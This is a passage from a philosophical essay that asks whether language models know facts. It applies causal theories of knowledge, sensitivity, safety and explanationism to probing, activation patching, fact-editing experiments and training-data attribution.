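Production is more promising, because Hall takes it to be transitive. If the fact helped to produce the state and the state helped to produce the answer, then the fact helped to produce the answer. But a patch shows only that the answer depends on the state. Even if the fact helped to produce the state, that doesn't guarantee that the fact helped to produce the answer or that the answer depends on the fact, as the example of Billy's run and trip showed. The researcher would need further evidence, like that for the Name Mover heads, that the state helped to produce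 the answer, and would also have to show that the fact helped to produce the state.

The first link need not be production, even when training has gone well. In Hall's example, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, but the rain did not help to produce it. Filtering the training data can have the same kind of effect. Ten web pages might each give a different invented founding year for a town, from 1841 to 1850. Fact-checkers consult the town's charter and delete the nine wrong pages, and a model trained on the remaining page answers "1847". If the town had been founded in 1850, they would have kept a different page, so the model's state depends on the founding year. But the founding did not influence what the surviving page says, and only led to the removal of pages that would have misled the model.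 This model therefore has Goldman's connection if that connection is dependence, but not if it is production.

Production can also connect a fact to an answer too easily. The Eiffel Tower's long presence in Paris helped make it famous, its fame helped make it a good example for an experiment, and the experiment led to the answer "Rome". So the tower's being in Paris may have helped produce the answer that it is in Rome. Anyone who relies on production still has to explain which of these connections are appropriate for knowledge.

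### What probing and patching show about representation

Perhaps we can find the missing link in the idea of representation. If a state represents the tower as being in Rome, it presumably has some relation to the tower already. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a model's inputs:

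- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Probes test the first criterion. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information they share is

$$I(Z; h) = S(Z) - S(Z \mid h)$$

where S is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe's average loss on new inputs can't be lower than the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known, so a low enough loss shows that the information is present.

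A researcher has to intervene to test use. Harding's intervention reduces the information about one property, as judged by every plausible probe, while leaving the information about other properties nearly unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. A switch to 99% for "was" would not count, because "was" is still singular. An ordinary patch also tests use, but less strictly, because it swaps everything that differs between the two states.

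To test for misrepresentation, a researcher instead corrects a state and checks whether a wrong output improves. Harding imagines that BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If a researcher shifts the state so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

Harding's examples concern linguistic properties, but we can extend the tests to the location of a landmark that a prompt mentions. While the tower is in Paris, shifting the edited model's state towards "Paris" corrects its answer, so the state misrepresents the location. After the move, the same shift makes a correct answer wrong. The result differs because the researcher has changed which answer is labelled correct. The test can therefore show that a state is correct, but not that the tower's location influenced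 the state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that a theory of representation doesn't need it. That leaves information and use, and the test for use doesn't compare the model with the world.

Harding stipulates the model's task to set aside the question of how its states come to be about the world. Geiger and colleagues similarly assume that the inputs and outputs already have meaning when they explain how a state in the middle of a network gets its content from its causal role. These choices are reasonable for explaining how a model performs a task, but they leave out the link from the fact to the internal state, which is the subject of Goldman's theory.

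Probing gives some indirect evidence about that part. Landmarks are in many different cities, so researchers can check whether a model's states match the actual locations without moving anything. If a probe trained on some landmarks also works on others, coincidence is unlikely, and the obvious alternative is that the training text reported where the landmarks are. These states would carry information about locations much as smoke carries information about fire, an example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). But a particular cloud of smoke can come from a smoke machine, and a probe can score well across a thousand landmarks even if one of them is the edited tower.

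### Facts in the prompt and facts from training

The untested link is much easier to test when the fact reaches the model through the prompt. Suppose a program reads a thermometer and writes "The server room is at 21 degrees" into a model's prompt, and the model then says whether the room is too hot. An experimenter can heat the room to 35 degrees. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", it depends on the temperature. The experimenter doesn't have to join two links, because they changed the fact itself and observed the answer. A patch can then show which internal state the dependence goes through, because copying that state from the 21-degree run into the 35-degree run should change the answer back to "no". Both runs use the same weights, so this test avoids the problem of comparing differently trained models.

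Most experiments on prompts change only the text. Wang and colleagues made up their sentences about Mary and John, so no real gift caused the answer "Mary".

For facts learned in training, researchers can change the text a model learns from, though they can't change something like the Eiffel Tower's location and wait for people to write about it. They could train one model on documents that date the founding of an invented town to 1847, train another on documents that date it to 1850, and compare the models' answers. Unlike a patch, this experiment lets all the weights change as they would in ordinary training.

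For comparison with their edits, Meng and colleagues further trained a single layer of a model on one false statement. The results below are for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The first two columns give the share of prompts on which the model preferred the new answer to the true one. The last gives the share of prompts about related subjects on which it still preferred the true answer, as it should have.

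| | Prompt with the new fact | Paraphrases | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Further training | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Further training with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| Direct edit | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Without the limit, training on a statement about one subject changed most of the answers about related ones. If the same happened with the Eiffel Tower, the model's answer about the Louvre would depend on a text that never mentions the Louvre. So an answer's dependence on a training text is weak evidence that the model learned the fact from that text. With the limit, the related answers mostly stayed the same, but the new fact often did not carry over to paraphrases. Training on one statement is a crude experiment, and documents mixed into a full training run might have cleaner effects.

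Researchers can also work backwards from an answer to the documents behind it. A simple measure compares the model trained on all documents D with one trained without document d:

$$\Delta(d) = \log P_{D}(A) - \log P_{D \setminus d}(A)$$

For a famous fact, this difference would be close to zero for every document, because thousands of others contain the same fact. Mueller described the same problem with two neurons, either of which would have been enough. Removing all the documents together would reveal their effect, but it would still only connect the text to the answer. Without the hoaxer's documents, the model would probably not answer "1847", but a historian would have to find out whether the town's real founding had any influence on those documents.

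Fierro and colleagues suggest that tracing an answer to training data could supply the justification that many definitions of knowledge require. Their formal definition is looser: a model knows something if it is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable. Once the tower has moved, the edited model seems to meet this definition unusually well, since the researchers know which matrix they changed and why the change leads to "Rome". The model would not qualify if only a link to training documents counted as justification. Under the looser definition, understanding the model counts toward knowledge, and people can understand a model very well even when it has no connection to the fact.

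### Tacit knowledge

Some philosophers use "knowledge" in a sense that doesn't require a connection to the fact. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies wanted a notion between explicit knowledge, which a system has when it looks up a stored rule, and mere conformity, which requires only that the system's outputs fit the rule. He set three conditions: the inputs and outputs must have meanings, a common mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a pattern of meaning, and those inputs must share a property that engages the mechanism.

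The second condition is the main one. Two networks might both answer "Paris" to many questions about the Eiffel Tower, one by using a single mechanism for all of them and the other by having memorised each answer separately. Changing the mechanism in the first network changes all of these answers, whereas changing one memorised answer in the second changes only that answer. Interventions can therefore settle whether a system has tacit knowledge in this sense.

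Davies denied that typical neural networks meet the third condition. The pattern of activations for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee", so no identical pattern is present each time to engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that similarity is enough. Transformers give related inputs nearby vectors, which tend to be processed similarly. As evidence, Budding cites the edits by Meng and colleagues, which carry over to paraphrases and mostly leave other facts unchanged. Budding treats this evidence as preliminary, partly because later researchers found that edits worked about as well in places that the search for important states had not identified.

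The argument uses interventions well, since they test the structure that Davies's definition requires. But by this standard, the edited model had tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome while the tower was still in Paris, and the tower's move made no difference to that knowledge. This would not be a problem for grammar, because on one common view the rules in a speaker's head determine what the speaker's grammar is, so there is no separate fact for them to match. The tower's location, however, is a fact separate from the model's internal state. Budding explicitly leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense, so a follower of Goldman can accept the whole argument and still deny that the edited model knows where the tower is.

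## Which relation rules out luck

If engineers rebuilt the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the edited model's answer would become true, but only by luck, because nothing suitable connects the answer to the tower's location. Philosophers disagree about which connections are suitable, and production and dependence each have a simple argument in their favor.

### An argument for each relation

The argument for production relies on the idea that luck is a matter of what actually happened:

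1. A single causal relation, either production or dependence, connects every belief that escapes luck to the fact it is about.
2. A backup that never acts cannot affect whether a belief is true by luck.
3. A backup that never acts can remove dependence, but it cannot remove production.
4. Therefore, the single relation is production.

The argument for dependence starts from what would have happened if the belief had been false:

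1. A belief is true by luck if the person would have held it even if it had been false.
2. If the person would not have held the belief had it been false, the belief depends on the fact.
3. Therefore, a belief escapes luck only if it depends on the fact.

Here premise 2 just applies the definition of dependence, so only premise 1 is open to dispute. Both arguments need adjusting to cover beliefs about the future, where the fact and the belief share a cause, but other cases are enough to test them.

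### Four cases

In Robert Nozick's example, usually called the grandmother case, a sick woman named Betty sees that Ann Marie is alive, and so knows it. If Ann Marie had died, Betty's family would have lied to her, and she would still have believed that Ann Marie was alive. Ann Marie's being alive helped to produce the belief, but the belief doesn't depend on it.

The second case comes from Goldman's 1976 paper. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in full view and believes it is a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to be looking at a real barn. Goldman expects most of us to deny that Henry knows it is a barn once we hear about the façades, and he admits that his 1967 theory cannot explain why, since the barn caused the belief in the ordinary way. To decide whether the belief depends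 on the barn, we have to know what would have stood there instead. Henry would not have believed he was seeing a barn if the field had been empty, but he would have if a façade had stood there. The result of a patch also depends on its source input, as with the Louvre and the Pantheon.

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes a man called Temp, who learns the temperature of a room from a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading varies at random. But a hidden helper watches it and adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. With R for the reading, T for the temperature and B for the temperature Temp believes it to be,

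$$T = R, \qquad B = R$$

Temp is always right about the temperature, but he doesn't seem to know it, because a helper adjusts the room to match the thermometer. If someone opened a window and cooled the room before the helper could react, the thermometer would still show the same number, and Temp would believe it. The thermometer's reading causes both the temperature and the belief, so the case has the structure of Goldman's Pattern 2. Under Goldman's 1967 theory, the belief still isn't knowledge, because Temp reconstructs the causal chain wrongly when he assumes that the temperature moved the thermometer.

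The fourth case is a constructed example of double prevention. An operator knows that a saboteur comes to the plant every night to set a pressure gauge to zero, and that he succeeds unless a guard is on duty. Tonight a guard stops him at the gate. The operator sees a normal reading on the gauge and concludes that the guard is on duty. Let S stand for the saboteur's coming, G for the guard's being on duty, T for the tampering, P for normal pressure, N for a normal reading and B for the operator's belief about the guard:

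$$T = S \wedge \neg G, \qquad N = P \wedge \neg T, \qquad B = N$$

When S, G and P are all 1, T is 0 and B is 1. Setting G to 0 makes T 1 and B 0, so the belief depends on the guard. By Hall's test, however, {P} is the only minimally sufficient set, so the pressure produced the belief without the guard's help. The guard only stopped the saboteur from interfering. If the saboteur was certain to come, the operator seems to know that the guard is on duty. Anyone who denies this will also have trouble explaining the ordinary knowledge that people gain from silence, such as Duke's knowledge that his friend's travel plans have not changed.

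| Case | Did the fact help produce the belief? | Does the belief depend on the fact? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty (Nozick's grandmother) | Yes | No, because the family would have lied | She knows |
| Henry and the fake barns | Yes | Not if a façade would have replaced the barn | He doesn't know, though some disagree |
| Temp and the helper | No | No, because the reading would have stayed the same | He doesn't know |
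| The operator and the guard | No | Yes | She seems to know |

Knowledge requires neither dependence nor production, since Betty knows without dependence and the operator knows without production. Premise 1 of the argument for production is therefore false. Henry's case is a problem for premise 2. The façades never affected him, so if he lacks knowledge because of them, something can bear on luck without affecting the believer.

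A defender of premise 2 could say that Henry does know, and Davies cites several works that question the usual verdict that he doesn't. The defender could also weaken the premise by distinguishing the façades from the family's lie. The lie would have reached Betty by a different method, hearsay instead of sight, whereas a façade would have fooled Henry by the method he was using. On this view, only threats to the believer's own method undermine knowledge, so a backup that uses another method is harmless.

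The argument for dependence fails in Betty's case, because she would have held her belief even if it had been false, yet it isn't true by luck. Here too, the obvious repair is to mention the method by which she formed it.

### Sensitivity

Nozick's repair, the usual definition of sensitivity, is that the person would not believe the proposition by the same method if it were false. Betty passes, because she couldn't have seen Ann Marie alive and well if Ann Marie had been dead. Sensitivity requires dependence, but only along the route that actually produced the belief. In the equations for Betty's case, this means holding the family's lie at its actual value of 0. Path patching freezes the other heads in the same way, which keeps a backup from responding. The operator also passes. Temp fails, and so does Henry if a façade would have replaced the barn.

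Sensitivity can also explain why strong evidence is not always enough for knowledge. Pritchard describes Lottie, who has a ticket in a large lottery. After the draw, she concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. Her belief is true, but it isn't knowledge. She could learn that she lost by reading the result in a newspaper, even though a misprint may be more likely than a winning ticket. If her ticket had won, she would still have believed from the odds that it had lost, but the newspaper would have printed her number.

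The main objection is that sensitivity excludes too much. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and a few minutes later believes it is in the basement. Pritchard says Ernie knows this. But Ernie's belief is not sensitive, because he would still have held it if the bag had caught on something on the way down. A defender could reply that Ernie knows only the weaker claim that the bag is in the basement unless something unusual happened.

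That reply doesn't help with an example in *Causal or Conditional or Explanatory-Relation Accounts*, in which someone cannot tell red from green but recognises blue very well. She looks at a blue surface and concludes that it isn't green. She seems to know this, yet if the surface had been green, she would have taken it for red and still believed that it wasn't green.

### Safety

Pritchard and others therefore prefer safety, which requires that the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. If nothing in the chute was likely to catch the bag, Ernie's belief is safe. Lottie's belief is unsafe because very little would have had to be different for her ticket to win. Safety depends on how similar the situations with a false belief are to the actual one, not on how probable they are.

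The phrase "in the same way" matters for beliefs that could not have been false. Suppose someone uses a broken calculator that shows random numbers, and it happens to show 156 for 12 × 13. The product could not have been anything else, but the calculator could easily have shown 157, and the person would have believed that, so the method is unsafe.

Safety requires only that belief and fact agree throughout the nearby situations, and Temp's helper ensures that they do. It therefore requires neither production nor dependence. *An Application in Epistemology* notes that philosophers often assume that only causal connections could make a belief safe or sensitive. Even if they are right about safety, Temp's case shows that the causal connection need not run from the fact to the belief. So replacing "would have held it" with "could easily have held it falsely" makes the premise of the argument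 for dependence more plausible, but the conclusion no longer follows.

Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, object that a person can know something even if her belief is neither safe nor sensitive. In their example, the most accurate clock in the world is in Smith's office, near a radioactive isotope. The isotope could decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith looks at the clock at 8:22, while it is still working perfectly. Bogardus and Perrin think she obviously knows the time. But she could easily have looked a minute later, seen a frozen clock and falsely believed that it was 8:22.

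Dario Mortini replies that we should consider only situations in which the environment is the same, and that the isotope's decay would change the environment. Bogardus and Perrin (2023), in *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections*, answer with the case of someone who teleports uncontrollably and keeps guessing where he is. He guesses that he is in a Waffle House and happens to be right. If we consider only situations in which he is in a Waffle House, his guess is safe. They add that Mortini's rule would probably make Henry's belief safe too, since replacing the barn with a façade would also change the environment.

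The case of Smith's clock makes it harder to attribute Henry's problem to threats to his own method. The isotope could have made her method fail, just as the façades could have made his fail, but neither had any effect. Anyone who thinks Smith knows and Henry doesn't has to find some other difference between them.

### Telling the fact apart from its rivals

Goldman himself explains Henry's case by saying that a person knows something only if they can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant alternative in which their belief is false. The façades make it a relevant alternative that the object is a façade, and Henry couldn't have told the difference.

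Goldman had given up his general causal requirement by 1976, but his analysis of perceptual knowledge still contains a causal condition. The object must cause the person's visual experience, and the experience must cause or sustain the belief. The object's being a barn doesn't have to be a cause, because its surface is what reflects the light. The analysis thus requires production by the object, but not by the fact that it is a barn. It also requires a restricted form of dependence, since no relevant alternative may lead to the same belief through an equivalent experience.

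For Goldman, two experiences are "equivalent" if they don't differ in any respect that is causally relevant to the belief. This definition lets someone know a thing even if they would make mistakes in other situations. Suppose Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and he would mistake a wolf for a dog. He still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would look quite different to him. Similarly, the person who can't tell red from green can still know that a surface is blue, because a green surface would not have looked blue to her.

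Goldman adds a condition on how the person acquired the ability. Sam has never been able to tell Judy from her twin, Trudy. One day he hits his head, and from then on he identifies someone as Judy only if she has a mole above her left eye. By coincidence, Judy has just developed such a mole. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubts that Sam knows which one he is looking at. Goldman requires that the tendency to form the belief have "an appropriate genesis", though he admits he can't say exactly what that is. The edited model resembles Sam because its tendency to answer "Rome" is also unrelated to the tower's move to Rome.

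The main objection is that the account doesn't specify which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asks whether Henry would know if the only façades were in Sweden. He leaves this question open, but is inclined to think that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle it, and that people's circumstances and what they have been discussing influence which alternatives they take seriously. This would explain why sceptical arguments are tempting. It also means that two people can disagree about whether Henry knows even if they agree about everything in the countryside.

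### Success through ability

Other theories focus on what the believer contributes. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A gust may blow a skilful shot off course and a second gust may blow it back, so the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a performance apt if it succeeds through competence, and he holds that a belief must be apt to count as knowledge.

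Ability conditions require something like production, in that the person's ability must bring about the success of the belief. Goldman's 1967 theory concerned the link from the fact to the belief instead. Betty's eyesight and the operator's reasoning meet the ability requirement. Temp's ability seems not to, because he is right thanks to the helper.

The usual objection is the case of Henry, whose excellent eyesight leads him to the truth. Sosa accepts that Henry has a basic kind of knowledge. Pritchard instead requires both that the belief be safe, which excludes Henry, and that its truth be the product of ability, which is meant to exclude Temp. Pritchard had earlier tried to use safety alone, as Carter explains in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*.

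Wajnerman Paz, in *Defensa de la epistemología anti-suerte*, argues that the anti-luck condition is enough without a separate condition on ability. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that Pritchard's two conditions are too weak even together, because they don't guarantee that the belief fits the fact rather than the reverse. Temp's case illustrates the worry, because his success is partly the product of an ability. He reads the number correctly, and with poor eyesight he might have got it wrong. Pritchard could answer that the relevant ability is finding out the temperature, not just reading a dial. But these abilities differ in whether the dial responds to the temperature, so this answer reintroduces dependence.

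*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* applies Sosa's distinction to language models. In one experiment, a model recommended speeding up a program by processing several numbers at once (vectorisation), saying this would reduce how often the processor fetched data from slower memory. The program did run faster, but not for that reason. The paper treats the success as accurate but not apt. But a wrong explanation doesn't show that the choice itself was a fluke, and the same objection applies to the paper's parallel to Gettier's cases.

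### Believing something because it is true

Bogardus and Perrin's version of explanationism requires the truth of a belief to play a crucial role in explaining why the person holds it. To identify what plays that role, they adapt a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. They start with a set of facts that explains the belief and make those facts more abstract until any further abstraction would spoil the explanation. The facts that remain are the "difference-makers".

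Despite this name, the theory doesn't require dependence. Bogardus and Perrin deny that if A explains B, then B would not have happened without A, and they give preemption as a counterexample. Ann Marie's being alive can therefore explain Betty's belief even though the family was ready to lie. The theory doesn't require production either. As Hall observed, explanations draw on both relations, and the guard's being on duty explains well why the gauge still shows a normal reading. Temp's belief has a different explanation, the random reading. Explanationism can therefore accept either relation, and it gives the usual verdict in these three cases.

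Bogardus and Perrin find Henry's case less clear. They compare it to a car getting a flat tyre on a road covered with nails and screws. The explanation needn't mention the particular nail that caused the flat, since any of the others could have done the same. Similarly, as the number of façades grows, the best explanation of Henry's belief may be that he is surrounded by things that look like barns. They consider it a virtue of the theory that its verdict is as uncertain as people's intuitions.

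Davies replies that the nail does explain the flat tyre, whatever the other nails would have done. Strevens allows a fact to have several minimal explanations, and a difference-maker need only belong to one of them. Davies concludes that explanationists should say that Henry knows. This seems right, because they can't count the façades against the explanation in Henry's case without also counting the family's readiness to lie against it in Betty's, unless they bring back something like safety or a restriction to one method.

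Another objection concerns a case in which both production and dependence are present. Micha sees a hologram of a vase on a pedestal and takes it for a real vase. The device projects an image of whatever is inside the pedestal, where a real vase is hidden. The hidden vase helped to produce Micha's belief that there is a vase in front of him, and without it he would have seen nothing. But Kenneth Boyce and Andrew Moon, who use the case against explanationism, say he doesn't know that a vase is there. Bogardus and Perrin answer that the vase's location plays no crucial role, since the hidden compartment could have been anywhere.

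Davies then changes the device so that it tracks where the viewer is facing and shows the hologram only when the hidden vase is in front of them. The vase's location now matters to the explanation. If Micha still lacks knowledge, then neither explanation nor the combination of production and dependence is enough for knowledge. But it is less obvious that Micha lacks knowledge here than in the original case, because the new device reliably detects vases in front of people and Micha is mistaken only about how it works.

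Davies also argues that a person can know a fact that doesn't explain their belief in it. Smith knows that Jones bought an item for $7, sold it for $8, bought it back for $9 and sold it again for $10. Smith works out that Jones made $2. He believes this because of the four prices and his arithmetic, not because Jones made $2. Bogardus and Perrin hold that a sound deduction lets a person "see" the truth of the conclusion in the premises, but Davies finds no reason to believe in this kind of seeing except that the theory requires it. Goldman's Pattern 2 suggests a simpler answer. The four trades explain both Jones's profit and Smith's belief, so an explanationist could accept a shared explanation in place of a direct one. The theory would then require another way to deny that Temp has knowledge, since the thermometer's reading explains both his belief and the temperature.

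### What would count as evidence about a model

These conditions call for different evidence about a language model:

| Condition | Relation it requires | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Dependence, with the method held fixed | Changing the fact, or the reports of it, and seeing whether the answer follows |
| Safety | Neither | Looking for false answers across many slightly different questions, contexts and training texts |
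| Discrimination | Production by the object, and dependence across relevant alternatives | Comparing inputs that are easy to confuse, and patching between them |
| Ability | Production, from the ability to the success | Accuracy across a subject, and tracing the answer to the mechanism responsible |
| Explanation | Either | The history of the training text, and what links it to the state and the answer |

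The server-room thermometer experiment is a good template for testing sensitivity, because the experimenter changes the temperature itself. The method also has to stay the same. If the language model could look up the temperature elsewhere whenever the prompt seemed odd, that second source might have the same role as Betty's family and hide a failure of the first.

Patching is most directly useful for Goldman's discrimination account. On this account, two situations are equivalent for a believer if the differences between the resulting experiences don't affect the belief. An interchange intervention can test this in a model, with internal states in place of experiences. Suppose two chemists share a surname and were born in different cities. If swapping the model's states for the two names never changes its answer about where either was born, any difference between those states is irrelevant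 to the answer. The model is then like Sam before his fall, and a right answer about one chemist would be luck.

Patching can also help establish what "the same way" means, which both sensitivity and safety leave open. Suppose a model says that Paris is the capital of France but also that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it names the largest city in both cases, its belief about France is unsafe, because the same method easily produces false beliefs. If it recalls the capital of France separately, its mistake about Australia may be as harmless as Oscar's about wolves. To test which method the model uses, a researcher could alter the state that carries the sizes of French cities, so that Lyon counts as larger than Paris, and see whether the model then names Lyon.

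But no single patch can show that a belief is safe. A successful patch makes the answer change by overriding the process that normally produces it. Safety concerns what that process does when nobody overrides it, across all the situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. The evidence has to come from many ordinary runs with varied inputs. If a model gave false answers in 5% of nearby cases, one randomly chosen test would miss the problem 95% of the time. It would take 59 independent tests to reduce the chance of missing it below 5%, since

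$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

Even then, random tests measure how often errors occur, but safety depends on how small a change can produce one. Fifty-nine randomly chosen tickets would almost certainly all be losing ones, but Lottie still doesn't know that hers has lost. Researchers should therefore also search deliberately for the smallest change that leads to a false answer. The model that named Berlin as the capital of Germany named Hamburg instead when the sentence was slightly different.

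Varying the prompt may not reveal luck that entered during training. The model that learned from the hoaxer's documents might answer "1847" no matter how the question is worded, but its belief is unsafe because the hoaxer could easily have made up 1848. Researchers could discover this by asking about other towns in the same documents, or by training more models on texts with a different invented year.

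Recent work on how well models hold on to their beliefs measures something related but different. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ask how often a belief survives when the model considers it together with other statements that it doesn't reject. If $X$ is the set of those statements, the stability of a belief $P$ is

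$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X}$$

A probe applied to the model's internal states for sentences of the form "Given x, P" estimates $\Pr(P \mid x)$. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of being true that the probe gives to any statement it classifies as believed. Across 12 models, the median average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The model's probability for a statement on its own typically accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

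Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that were about equally probable but differed in stability, and challenged the model about each belief three times. On average, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This difference was statistically clear in only 11 of the 36, and one other combination showed a statistically clear difference in the opposite direction.

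Stability most resembles a condition that Nozick added to sensitivity, which is that the person would still believe the proposition if it were still true but other things were slightly different. A safe belief has to be true in the nearby situations where the person holds it, while a stable belief only has to persist. Dies and colleagues warn that a false belief that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable. Belief in the hoaxer's date could be just as stable, whether or not settlers founded the town in 1847.
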